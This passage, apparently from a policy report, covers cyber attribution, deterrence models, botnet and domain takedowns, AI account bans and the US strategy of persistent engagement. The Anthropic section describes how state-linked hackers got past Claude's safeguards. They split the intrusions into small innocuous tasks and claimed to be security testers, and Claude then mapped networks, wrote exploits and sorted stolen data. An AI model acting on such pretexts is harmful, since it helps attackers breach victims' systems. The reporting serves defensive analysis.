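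The study covers only public reports, so the companies may tell paying subscribers more. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, responded that it is reasonable for companies to concentrate on what they know best, and that publicly funded bodies should fill any gap. But if governments and scholars rely on the companies' reports in the meantime, they will tend to see the attackers that American customers already fear.

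### How better attribution can weaken deterrence

A defender that keeps suspecting the same few countries can encourage others to attack. Baliga and colleagues show why in a mathematical model with several possible attackers and one defender. The defender has imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. It gains from retaliating against the right attacker and loses from retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough.

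Suppose the evidence fits countries A and B equally well. If A attacks a times a year and B attacks b times, the defender should believe that A is responsible with probability

a / (a + b)

If countries A and B are the only suspects and attack equally often, each is 50% likely to be guilty of a given attack. If A triples its attacks, its probability of guilt rises to 75% and B's falls to 25%. B is now less likely to suffer retaliation, so it has more reason to attack. One country's aggression therefore encourages the rest, even if they never cooperate. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating first against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

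In the model, the defender can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened, or blame the wrong country. Reducing false alarms always helps deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the new detections are no harder to attribute than the old ones. But detecting attacks that the defender often blames on the wrong country can weaken deterrence more than missing them would, because the defender's evidence becomes less reliable and it may hesitate to retaliate even against the guilty country.

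Too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose a defender retaliates whenever it is at least 70% sure who attacked it. Out of 100 incidents with similar evidence, the suspect is guilty in 80 and innocent in 20. The defender is 80% sure each time, so it always retaliates. Investigators then develop a technique that conclusively proves guilt in half of the cases where the suspect is guilty and never incriminates an innocent suspect.

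| Illustrative figures | Incidents | Suspect guilty | Defender's certainty | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technique | 100 | 80 | 80% | Yes |
| After it, with proof | 40 | 40 | 100% | Yes |
| After it, without proof | 60 | 40 | 67% | No |

The defender no longer punishes an innocent suspect, but a guilty one now escapes punishment half the time. The suspect therefore has more reason to attack. As it attacks more often, it becomes more likely to be the culprit in cases without proof. The defender will then resume some retaliation, but only because attacks have increased.

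Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government would do better to commit in advance to stronger retaliation after attacks that are easy to attribute, and sometimes to weaker retaliation after ambiguous ones. They add that it should concentrate on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive.

The model shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure what actually happens. It also assumes that one defender receives all the evidence and decides how to respond. In practice, companies gather much of the evidence and publish it when they like. A detailed report like Mandiant's can lead the public to expect the same standard of proof every time, which makes a justified response harder to defend when the evidence is less clear. A report that catalogues a group's malware and servers can also help other attackers imitate that group, and the model predicts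 that they will prefer to imitate aggressive groups whose attacks are easy to recognise.

### Anthropic as a witness

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gave the company evidence that neither Mandiant nor an intelligence agency would normally have. Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September and spent ten days tracing the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, labelled the hackers GTG-1002. In a summary published the same day, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them.

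The hackers had built software that broke each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude mapped the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Only a handful of the roughly thirty intended break-ins succeeded, perhaps partly because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

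The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so a victim's records would have shown familiar techniques used at unusual speed. The Stack recounts that a month earlier, the security company Volexity had to infer another group's use of AI from its nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Anthropic had the hackers' instructions to Claude, but it could see only what happened through Claude, not the hackers' other tools or the people who received the stolen data.

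The public report ran to 13 pages but did not explain why Anthropic blamed China. The next day, the company corrected its summary, which had said thousands of requests per second instead of thousands in total, often several per second.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). His reasons resemble Mandiant's, but outsiders can check far fewer of them.

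| Evidence | Mandiant, 2013 | Anthropic, 2025 | How an attacker could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and addresses | Shanghai networks; over 3,000 indicators released | Overlap with earlier Chinese groups; details not public | Use servers or tools linked to another group |
| Targets | 141 organisations, many in industries China considers strategic | About thirty organisations, matching the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security | Add decoy victims |
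| Habits | Chinese keyboard settings; three online identities | Work from nine to six on weekdays, with an apparent break on a Chinese holiday | Change the settings or the hours |
| Culprit | A named military unit | A state-sponsored group, with no agency named | Imitate a better-known group |

China disputed the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Many security researchers cared less about who was responsible than about what they could do in response. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without technical indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people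 had intervened.

Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. That helps those organisations but not a small company without such an agreement. The missing indicators made the report less useful, but they did not make the attribution less likely to be right.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He was not neutral, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing such models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing how capable Claude was, but it also had to admit that spies had used deception to get past Claude's safeguards.

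### Who can check the conversation logs

Anthropic's strongest evidence is its customers' private conversations with Claude. It can't easily publish them, because they may contain victims' passwords and stolen data, and because other hackers would learn from the successful prompts how to get past the safeguards. But without the conversations, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has misread a log or left out something inconvenient.

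Victims can confirm part of the company's claim by comparing the times of instructions to Claude with activity on their own servers. A match would show that the Claude account was involved in the break-in, but not who was using it. Another AI developer might recognise the same operators among its own customers. Intelligence agencies are best placed to test the link to a government, though they may be unable to explain their conclusion publicly. These checks don't help the public much unless whoever makes them is free to publish the results.

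Anthropic's later disclosures are easier to test. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Russian-speaking group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This time the company included technical indicators and noted that its attribution agreed with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the group's attacks through hotel wifi. The agreement is useful because Microsoft sees different evidence, although a company that has read another's conclusions may be inclined to repeat them.

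For the most serious accusations, an independent examiner should read the logs in confidence and publish a judgement with a stated level of confidence. The investigative board proposed in the House could do this if Congress gave it access to the logs. Accusations that don't involve break-ins need the same scrutiny. AP reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Beijing also dismissed as groundless the American agencies' accusation that Chinese AI developers were copying American models through distillation. A developer is even less independent when the intruders are its own AI agents.

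The standard of proof should depend on the action being considered. A developer needs only evidence of misuse to ban an account or warn a target, and it may never need to know which government was involved. A government needs much more evidence to sanction a foreign ministry, so it should use a developer's report as the starting point for its own investigation.

### When attackers run the model themselves

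This evidence exists only because the hackers used a model on Anthropic's servers. They could instead download an open-weight model, one with published weights, and run it on their own machines. The developer would then have no logs to read and no account to ban. If the hackers rented computing power, the cloud company would still have payment and network records, but it would not normally see the instructions they gave the model.

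Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. But they may have wanted the best tool available and expected their cover story to last. Either way, developers' reports have a selection problem similar to that of security companies' reports, because they describe only attackers who used a monitored service. Even a large sample, such as the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed for the year to March 2026, leaves out attackers who never opened an account.

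The software that directs the model is also spreading. In its September report, Anthropic noted that freely available programs such as PentAGI now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build. In August 2026 Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack that it suspected came from groups linked to China. The best public account, summarised in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, comes from the Israeli company Dream, which concluded that AI agents had operated through open-source software of this kind. Like Volexity, Dream was interpreting the operation from outside.

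Without a developer's logs, investigators have to rely on Mandiant's methods, and AI is making some of those less reliable. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication no longer shows whether a government is behind it, since lone hackers can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. The Russian-speaking group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, so published indicators may go out of date much faster. Attackers' working hours will also reveal less as agents need fewer human approvals. The choice of targets should remain informative for longer, because someone still has to decide what is worth stealing, but investigators can seldom identify a culprit from that alone.

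## Taking down botnets and criminal infrastructure

Defenders can often disable an attacker's machines without knowing who the attacker is. A takedown means seizing or disabling the servers, domains or malware that an attacker relies on. The usual target is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Each device regularly contacts a domain or server for instructions, so whoever takes over that address can cut the operator off. The two main legal routes in the United States are a company's civil lawsuit against the operator and an FBI search warrant obtained in a criminal investigation.

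### How a company seizes a domain

In June 2026 Microsoft took the civil route against StealC, malware that steals passwords, and Amadey, which installs StealC and other malware on infected computers. The public notice of the lawsuit, Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), gives the dates:

1. Microsoft's investigators drew up a list of the domains and internet addresses that controlled the malware. They found more than 200, according to Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026).
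2. On 10 June the company filed a sealed lawsuit in Florida against five unknown people. Secrecy kept the operators from moving to new domains first.
3. The next day a judge who had heard only Microsoft's side issued a temporary restraining order.
4. Microsoft took the order to the companies that register domains, which had to transfer the listed ones to Microsoft or disable them.
5. On 24 June Microsoft published the court papers, which also served as formal notice to the defendants. They had 21 days to answer or risk losing by default.
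6. On 7 July the judge issued a preliminary injunction, which keeps such an order in force while the case continues.

The company has to argue that the hackers are harming it as well as its customers. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2020), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Microsoft relied on computer fraud law, trademark law and the old tort of interfering with someone's property. In such cases, the judge weighs the harm, the strength of the claim, the hardship to each side and the public interest. The hackers rarely appear in court, so the judge is usually the only person who questions the company's evidence.

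Google obtained a similar order in June 2025 against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave domain registries three business days to start moving the botnet's domains to Google's control. The court also asked hosting companies to block the botnet's traffic, preserve the evidence and say nothing to the defendants until these steps were complete.

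Once a company controls a domain, infected devices contact the company's server instead of the criminals'. The malware stays on the device but receives no commands. Nobody asks the device's owner for consent, and the owner may find out only if someone passes on a warning. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, often helps with this by sending internet providers lists of the addresses of infected devices.

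### When the company gets it wrong

Microsoft's worst mistake in court-ordered takedowns came in 2014, when a Nevada judge gave it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose customers use its domains to reach their own computers. Microsoft planned to block only the addresses that malware used, but its servers also cut off legitimate ones. No-IP, which had received no warning, said the disruption affected nearly five million addresses used by 1.8 million customers. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Microsoft began returning the domains two days later and admitted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly helped the criminals. The two companies reached a confidential settlement, according to The Register (2014).

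A court normally requires the company to post a bond, which can compensate anyone the order wrongly harms. Google's bond was $75,000, which would be about four cents each if divided among No-IP's customers. The Google order protects innocent users better, because it tells hosting companies to move those users' material to new domains and notify them. But people who lose service for a few days are still unlikely to recover their losses.

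### How the FBI cleans a private device

The criminal route goes further, because the FBI can change the infected device itself. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country, if the computers are in at least five judicial districts. Before that, agents generally needed a separate warrant in each district.

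The FBI used this power in April 2021, after hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web browser. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of American servers remained infected. With a judge's permission, agents sent a command through each remaining web shell to copy the shell as evidence and then delete it. The agents did not install Microsoft's security fixes or look for other malware, so the owners still had to do both.

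In December 2023 the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of home and office routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used to disguise its intrusions into American infrastructure. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. Restarting a router removed the block, and most of the routers were old models that the manufacturers no longer updated, so hackers could infect them again.

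In April 2026 the FBI changed settings on routers that Russian military intelligence had been using to steal passwords. The routers were in more than 23 states, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI accessed the routers by the same method the Russians had used, without telling the owners first. The government had tested the commands on the affected router models, and owners could undo the changes by resetting the router.

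A judge's approval therefore replaces the owner's consent. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to tell the owner, but usually does so afterwards, by email or through the internet provider. If a command broke a router, the owner could file a claim against the government, but federal law bars many claims over decisions left to officials' judgment. No failure comparable to the No-IP one is publicly known from these court-approved operations. The FBI has kept its commands narrow, which lowers the risk but leaves the original weakness unfixed.

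### Six takedowns

| Case | What the defenders did | Reported scale | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Microsoft disabled servers; US Cyber Command disrupted the botnet separately | Over 1 million computers | New campaigns within months |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police from eight countries seized servers and replaced the malware | 1.6 million computers | Back after ten months |
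| Exchange servers, April 2021 | The FBI deleted web shells | Hundreds of servers | Owners still had to install fixes |
| Volt Typhoon's routers, December 2023 | The FBI deleted malware and blocked control | Hundreds of routers | Attempts to rebuild within days |
| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | Microsoft and governments seized domains | 394,000 computers | Near its usual level by July |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March 2026 | US agents seized domains and servers; Canada and Germany pursued suspects | Over 3 million devices | Imitators already competing for the same devices |

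Criminals used the TrickBot malware to steal bank logins and spread ransomware, and officials feared it could disrupt the 2020 presidential election. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft uses trademark law to disrupt Trickbot botnet* (2020) describes how Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, spent about ten days interfering with the botnet and filled its database with records of millions of fake victims. Microsoft meanwhile won a court order, partly by arguing that TrickBot copied its code. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Court orders seizure of ransomware botnet controls as U.S. election nears*, this was Microsoft's first use of copyright law to seize servers from hosting companies that did not know what their customers were doing.

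Within days, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers they had first identified. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those, or 94% of all the servers combined. But by February 2021, the security company Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most widespread malware in the world. SC Media reported that Symantec, one of Microsoft's partners, had warned that complete eradication would probably need governments in several jurisdictions. Still, the election was over by February, and the defenders arguably needed only a few weeks' delay.

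The Emotet takedown lasted longer, probably because police attacked several parts of the operation at once. They took over hundreds of servers, searched premises in Ukraine and sent infected computers a file that uninstalled the malware on 25 April 2021. The file also reached American computers, but the Justice Department stressed that foreign police, not FBI agents, had put it on the servers. Emotet returned that November, spreading through machines infected with TrickBot.

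Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes action against about 2,300 domains while the Justice Department seized the malware's central controls. The operators announced three new domains within a day, and the government seized those the day after. Microsoft expected the operators to keep rebuilding, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025) reports that the company hoped for a court monitor who could approve further seizures quickly. By July, the security company Trend Micro counted nearly as many targeted accounts as before. Activity fell again in September after someone published personal details of Lumma's alleged operators. Some of their customers moved to StealC, which Microsoft took down nine months later.

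The March 2026 operation was arguably the year's most important, because the four botnets were large and causing record damage. These botnets flood a target with traffic until it fails. In November 2025, Aisuru launched an attack nearly six times larger than the biggest of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that nearly two dozen technology companies helped the investigators. In January, a security firm had published the weakness that Kimwolf exploited to spread. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets copied the technique.

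Sality, which authorities dismantled at the end of August, had infected more devices, but it took 23 years to reach its total of 11 million. It had no central server to seize, because infected machines passed instructions to one another. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, explains that the security company CrowdStrike tampered with each machine's list of other infected machines until they lost contact permanently. CrowdStrike says the operator cannot recover the botnet, which would be a rare result if true. Officials have not named the operator, who remains free to build another.

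### What the Cambridge studies measured

The number of domains seized measures defenders' effort, but not whether attacks fell. The best evidence on attack levels comes from attack-for-hire services, websites that let customers knock a target offline for a few dollars a month. Researchers can count these attacks independently by running decoy servers that attackers try to use.

In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 DDoS-for-hire services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one of them was back under a new domain three days later. A separate study led from Cambridge found that attacks recovered within weeks.

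A larger campaign began on 14 December 2022, when police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and several other sources. Of the 48 services, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones.

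The number of attacks fell by every measure. The last column below gives the study's statistical estimates as percentages. These estimates account for trends and seasonal changes and cover the whole disrupted period, so they are smaller than the initial drops.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Initial drop | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
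| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type these services favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The services' own claims | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The estimates are imprecise. For the Cambridge decoys, plausible effects range from about 3% to 62%. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so the takedown may have caused only part of the drop. Vu and colleagues estimated an overall reduction of 20 to 40% that lasted about six weeks at most. Even a 40% reduction for six weeks prevents less than 5% of a year's attacks.

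The second wave of seizures, in May 2023, had no clear effect on attacks, so repeating seizures may not keep attacks down. All 11 services that lost domains came back, half within 42 hours. Nine had been through the first wave, and they now typically needed about an hour to get a newly registered domain working. Services had also begun to register domains outside the United States, and the share of seized domains registered in the country fell from 88% to 69%. Two large services, which claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves.

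### Mostly delay

The record suggests that takedowns are a temporary form of denial. Attacks are harder to carry out while the servers are down, but the operators, their skills and usually the vulnerable devices remain. Emotet's ten-month absence shows that defenders can make the disruption last longer if they also clean victims' machines and pursue the operators. Takedowns are most useful when defenders need protection until a particular date, such as an election, or can use the pause to warn victims.

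Takedowns deter some people. Of the services seized in December 2022, 23 never returned. One operator wrote in a chat channel that the income was too risky, and another tried to sell his code. Users of a popular hacking forum had once dismissed British police as incapable, but now worried about arrest. The operators who stayed were presumably the most committed, which may explain why the second wave achieved so little.

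Customers may be easier to deter than operators. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. The advertisements had a longer effect than the seizures and cost far less, but they depended on customers who were often teenagers and could be frightened by a legal warning.

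Intelligence services have much less to fear. Days after the FBI cleaned the Volt Typhoon routers, the network company Lumen saw the hackers trying to retake some 2,000 devices, and the security company SecurityScorecard reported in November 2024 that they were rebuilding. American authorities continue to seize such infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) describes how they took the domains of two hacking platforms in August 2026. These seizures slow the hackers and take away their tools, but a government that wants the access can pay for new ones.

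### Banning an account

An AI developer can respond faster than Microsoft or the FBI, because attackers who use a hosted model need the developer's servers for every step. The developer can ban an account or cancel the digital key that lets a customer's software reach the model. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them while tracing the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025. It did not need a court order, because its customers had accepted terms of use that forbid hacking.

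Cloud companies can also stop renting computing power to a customer. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and, about seven weeks after the report, disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by then.

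Some hosting companies will not cooperate. In October 2026, authorities seized the domain of Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host that rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers tracked. If AI developers and reputable cloud companies become stricter, bulletproof hosts will have a reason to offer the specialised chips that AI needs.

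| | Civil seizure | FBI cleaning | AI ban or revoked computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, after hearing one side | A judge, after hearing one side | The company |
| Speed | A day for the StealC order, after an investigation | About six weeks from disclosure to cleaning in the Exchange case | Minutes once the company decides |
| Who is told | Providers first, defendants later | Owners, usually afterwards | The customer, sometimes without reasons |
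| Remedy for error | Return to court; claim on the bond | Claim against the government | Appeal to the same company |
| How the attacker returns | A new domain | Reinfecting the device | A new account, a stolen key or another provider |

An AI developer can ban a user quickly because it acts as both investigator and judge. It will sometimes be wrong, since a security tester probing a client's network gives a model much the same instructions as a criminal. The hackers in the Chinese campaign took advantage of this by posing as testers, and genuine testers can lose their accounts because they look like criminals. When a ban is mistaken, the developer loses one subscription, but the customer's business may stop. If developers share lists of suspicious users, one developer's mistake could shut a customer out of several models.

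Many people reach AI models through a reseller or another company's product, so cancelling that company's entire access to stop one abuser would cut off legitimate users, as Microsoft did in the No-IP case. Developers should cancel the narrowest access key that stops the abuse, explain why unless the explanation would help an attacker, and have someone who did not make the decision review any appeal. Officials who want a customer banned should normally need a court order, because otherwise they could use a company's terms of use to obtain a ban that a judge might have refused.

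Companies can also go to court when a ban isn't enough. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service and sold tools for using the service to make harmful images. Cancelling the keys stopped that access, but the group could steal more, so Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. This is the closest AI equivalent of the botnet cases, and Microsoft used largely the same legal procedure.

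The effect of bans is still uncertain. Developers announce how many accounts they close, but there seems to be no public study like Cambridge's that tracks how soon the banned users return. Developers could let independent researchers measure this without revealing customers' names.

### Why downloaded weights are out of reach

All these methods depend on a connection that somebody else can cut or use. A botnet operator must send instructions to the infected devices, and a customer of a hosted model must send each request to the developer. Someone running downloaded weights needs no such connection, and the developer cannot delete the weights remotely. Police with a warrant would have to find the computer and then every other copy of the weights.

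Closing the download page does not remove copies that people already have. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped distribute the model, but users had already copied it onto their own machines. When a developer publishes weights deliberately, having a copy is also generally legal, so a court has no obvious grounds to order its removal.

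A cloud company can still refuse to rent chips to someone who runs a downloaded model for attacks, but it first has to recognise the customer, who may have used a false name. A smaller model may not need rented chips. Against these users, defenders are left with the older methods of blocking each attack as it arrives and identifying the people behind it.

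## Defend forward and persistent engagement

Criminals and intelligence services usually replace the servers they lose, so a defender who relies on takedowns has to keep repeating them. Since 2018, under a policy called defend forward, the US Defense Department has disrupted hostile cyber activity at or near its source, mostly on networks outside the United States. Cyber Command does this through persistent engagement, contesting adversaries continuously instead of waiting to respond to an attack. The scholars who developed persistent engagement think it should replace deterrence for most hostile activity in cyberspace.

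### Constant contact

Richard Harknett, a political scientist, was scholar in residence at Cyber Command in 2016. In 2017, he and Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, published *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*. Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, later wrote the book *Cyber Persistence Theory* with them.

Harknett explained the reasoning in a 2017 Fifth Domain interview, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*. In a nuclear war the attacker always gets through, so a state is safe only if its enemies choose not to attack. In conventional war the advantage moves between attack and defence as weapons and tactics change. Harknett calls cyberspace "offense-persistent" because a defender can stop a particular intrusion without much reducing the attacker's ability to try again.

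Because networks are interconnected, hostile states are in constant contact with one another. Each new version of a program also changes what they can attack, because it closes old weaknesses and opens new ones. Deterrence aims to prevent hostile action, which Harknett considers the wrong goal for cyberspace because such action is constant there.

Attackers can also gain a great deal without doing anything that looks like war. In the essay collection *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and colleagues, 2020), General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, describes campaigns of operations that are each too small to provoke a military response but together wear down American power. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett, in *Letter to the Editor* (2023), give the example of North Korea, which pays for missiles partly by stealing money online. The thefts make American missile defences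 less effective, though no single theft resembles an attack on them.

Suppose a thief steals $2 million worth of designs every week. He takes $104 million in a year, but a government that has promised to retaliate only for a single loss above $50 million never has to act.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, add that American officials have kept their threats deliberately vague. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that ambiguous commitments invite small probes. They also doubt that attackers have often lost more from sanctions and indictments than they gained from their attacks. In terms of the earlier worked example, persistent engagement tries to lower p, the attacker's chance of success, and raise C, the cost of each attempt, and does not depend on raising the expected penalty, qS.

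Advocates of persistent engagement would keep deterrence for crises and wars. No state has launched a cyberattack on the United States destructive enough to count as armed conflict, and these advocates accept that threats seem to have helped prevent one.

### An alternative to deterrence, or part of it?

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to compare cyber strategies. The commission took its name from a project in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. It also began with separate task forces, but its March 2020 report combined their approaches into one strategy, "layered cyber deterrence".

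In the first layer, the United States and its allies promote norms of acceptable behaviour. In the second, the government works with companies to remove weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The commission put defend forward mainly in the third layer, which imposes consequences on attackers. It also broadened the concept beyond military operations to include diplomacy, law enforcement and economic measures.

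Joshua Rovner, who had advised the commission, thought this was confused. In *Did the Cyberspace Solarium Commission Live Up to its Name?* (2020), he points out that Cyber Command had adopted persistent engagement because deterrence was not working, and the commission now wanted it to serve a deterrence strategy. He argues that most crime, propaganda and spying falls outside deterrence theory anyway. Threats of retaliation are believable against damaging attacks on critical infrastructure, and he worries that stretching deterrence to cover everything else will make it weaker against those attacks. Fischerkeller and colleagues also insist that persistent engagement is an alternative to deterrence, though they accept that it may discourage some adversaries over time.

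James Miller, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Neal Pollard support the operations but not all of the theory behind them. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), they object to Fischerkeller and Harknett's suggestion that states are tacitly settling the limits of an "agreed competition" below the level of war. The United States never agreed to election interference or the theft of trade secrets, and calling them part of an agreed competition makes them harder to condemn. Governments also answer hacking with sanctions and criminal charges, so Miller and Pollard see little sense in treating cyberspace as a separate contest.

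Much of this dispute is about what to call an operation that both sides would carry out. Wiping an attacker's server stops him whether or not he changes his mind. If he gives up because his servers keep disappearing, he has been deterred by denial, at least on Nye's broad definition. The label matters more when judging results, because deterrence should eventually lead adversaries to attempt fewer attacks, whereas persistent engagement could succeed even if they attempted just as many and achieved less.

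### Hunting, publishing and disrupting

A hunt-forward operation starts when another government invites an American team and decides what networks it may search. The team, from Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, works beside local staff for weeks or months, looking for intruders' tools and unexplained activity. The host can remove what the team finds, and the Americans learn methods that the same intruders may be using in the United States. Teams went to Montenegro before the 2020 American election and to Albania after Iran's attack in 2022. By late 2023, Cyber Command had carried out more than 50 deployments of this kind.

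Since November 2018 the force has also uploaded captured malware to VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where security companies compare samples. Security products can then recognise the malware, so the attacker has to rewrite it or find another tool. Publishing malware doesn't require access to the attacker's machines, and it protects people who have no connection to Cyber Command.

Disruption is more aggressive. Cyber Command enters servers that an adversary uses and blocks, corrupts or deletes what is on them. The servers may be in the adversary's country, which officials call "red space", or in a third country, which they call "gray space". According to the Solarium Commission, a 2018 presidential memorandum and provisions in that year's defence act made the new posture possible. The memorandum let the military approve many operations without the lengthy review by other departments that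 had slowed them.

### Where companies fit

The armed forces carry out these operations, but they depend on companies at almost every stage. Monarez and Goldman (2021), in *Persistent Engagement and the Private Sector*, argue that persistent engagement can form the basis of a national strategy if companies are central to it "rather than an afterthought". A security company may be the first to see an intrusion inside the United States. When Cyber Command discovers a software weakness abroad, the software's maker has to write the fix and its customers have to install it. Cloud companies own many of the servers that attackers rent.

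Nakasone wanted to build relationships with likely targets before a crisis, and to replace occasional exchanges with continuous work. According to advice in the ABA Journal, companies should identify their red lines in advance and tell the government how best to defend them. A bank, for example, might name the system that settles payments at the end of each day. The government would then know which preparations by foreign hackers to treat as urgent, although it would not have promised to act.

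Companies also take a risk by cooperating, since a cloud provider that helps the American military may lose customers in countries where the military operates. That risk matters more for persistent engagement than for a single investigation, because the government is asking for ongoing help.

### The 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election. *The Washington Post* reported that Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access on 6 November 2018, the day of the midterm elections, and kept it offline for about another day while officials counted votes. In the weeks before, American operators had messaged individual Russians to show that they knew their identities. President Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorised the attack on the company.

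Miller and Pollard considered the operation a success because it appeared to reduce the danger to the election without immediate retaliation. They quoted Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar, who wrote that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you". That is a fair defence of an operation that, like the disruption of the TrickBot botnet before the 2020 election, had to work for only a short time.

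But nobody has published evidence of what the agency would have done in those two days. It had been spreading propaganda all year, so the outage could have prevented false rumours on election night but not the months of earlier posts. American intelligence agencies later found that the same network was active during the 2020 campaign, partly through people it had hired in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria. The agency's return is harder to reconcile with the view that the 2018 operation was deterrence than with persistent engagement, whose supporters never expected one operation to end the contest.

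### Ukraine before the invasion

Cyber Command sent a small team to Ukraine in early December 2021 and soon enlarged it to about 40 people, its largest hunt-forward team until then. The team left before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and Cyber Command continued to help from abroad.

The *Financial Times* reported that American soldiers, contractors and company employees searched Ukrainian networks before the war and found malware that could have wiped the railways' computers. They removed it, and the trains carried about a million refugees in the first ten days of the war. Similar malware went unnoticed at the border police, whose computers failed at a crossing into Romania as people were trying to leave. The contrast is unusually good evidence that hunting for malware can work.

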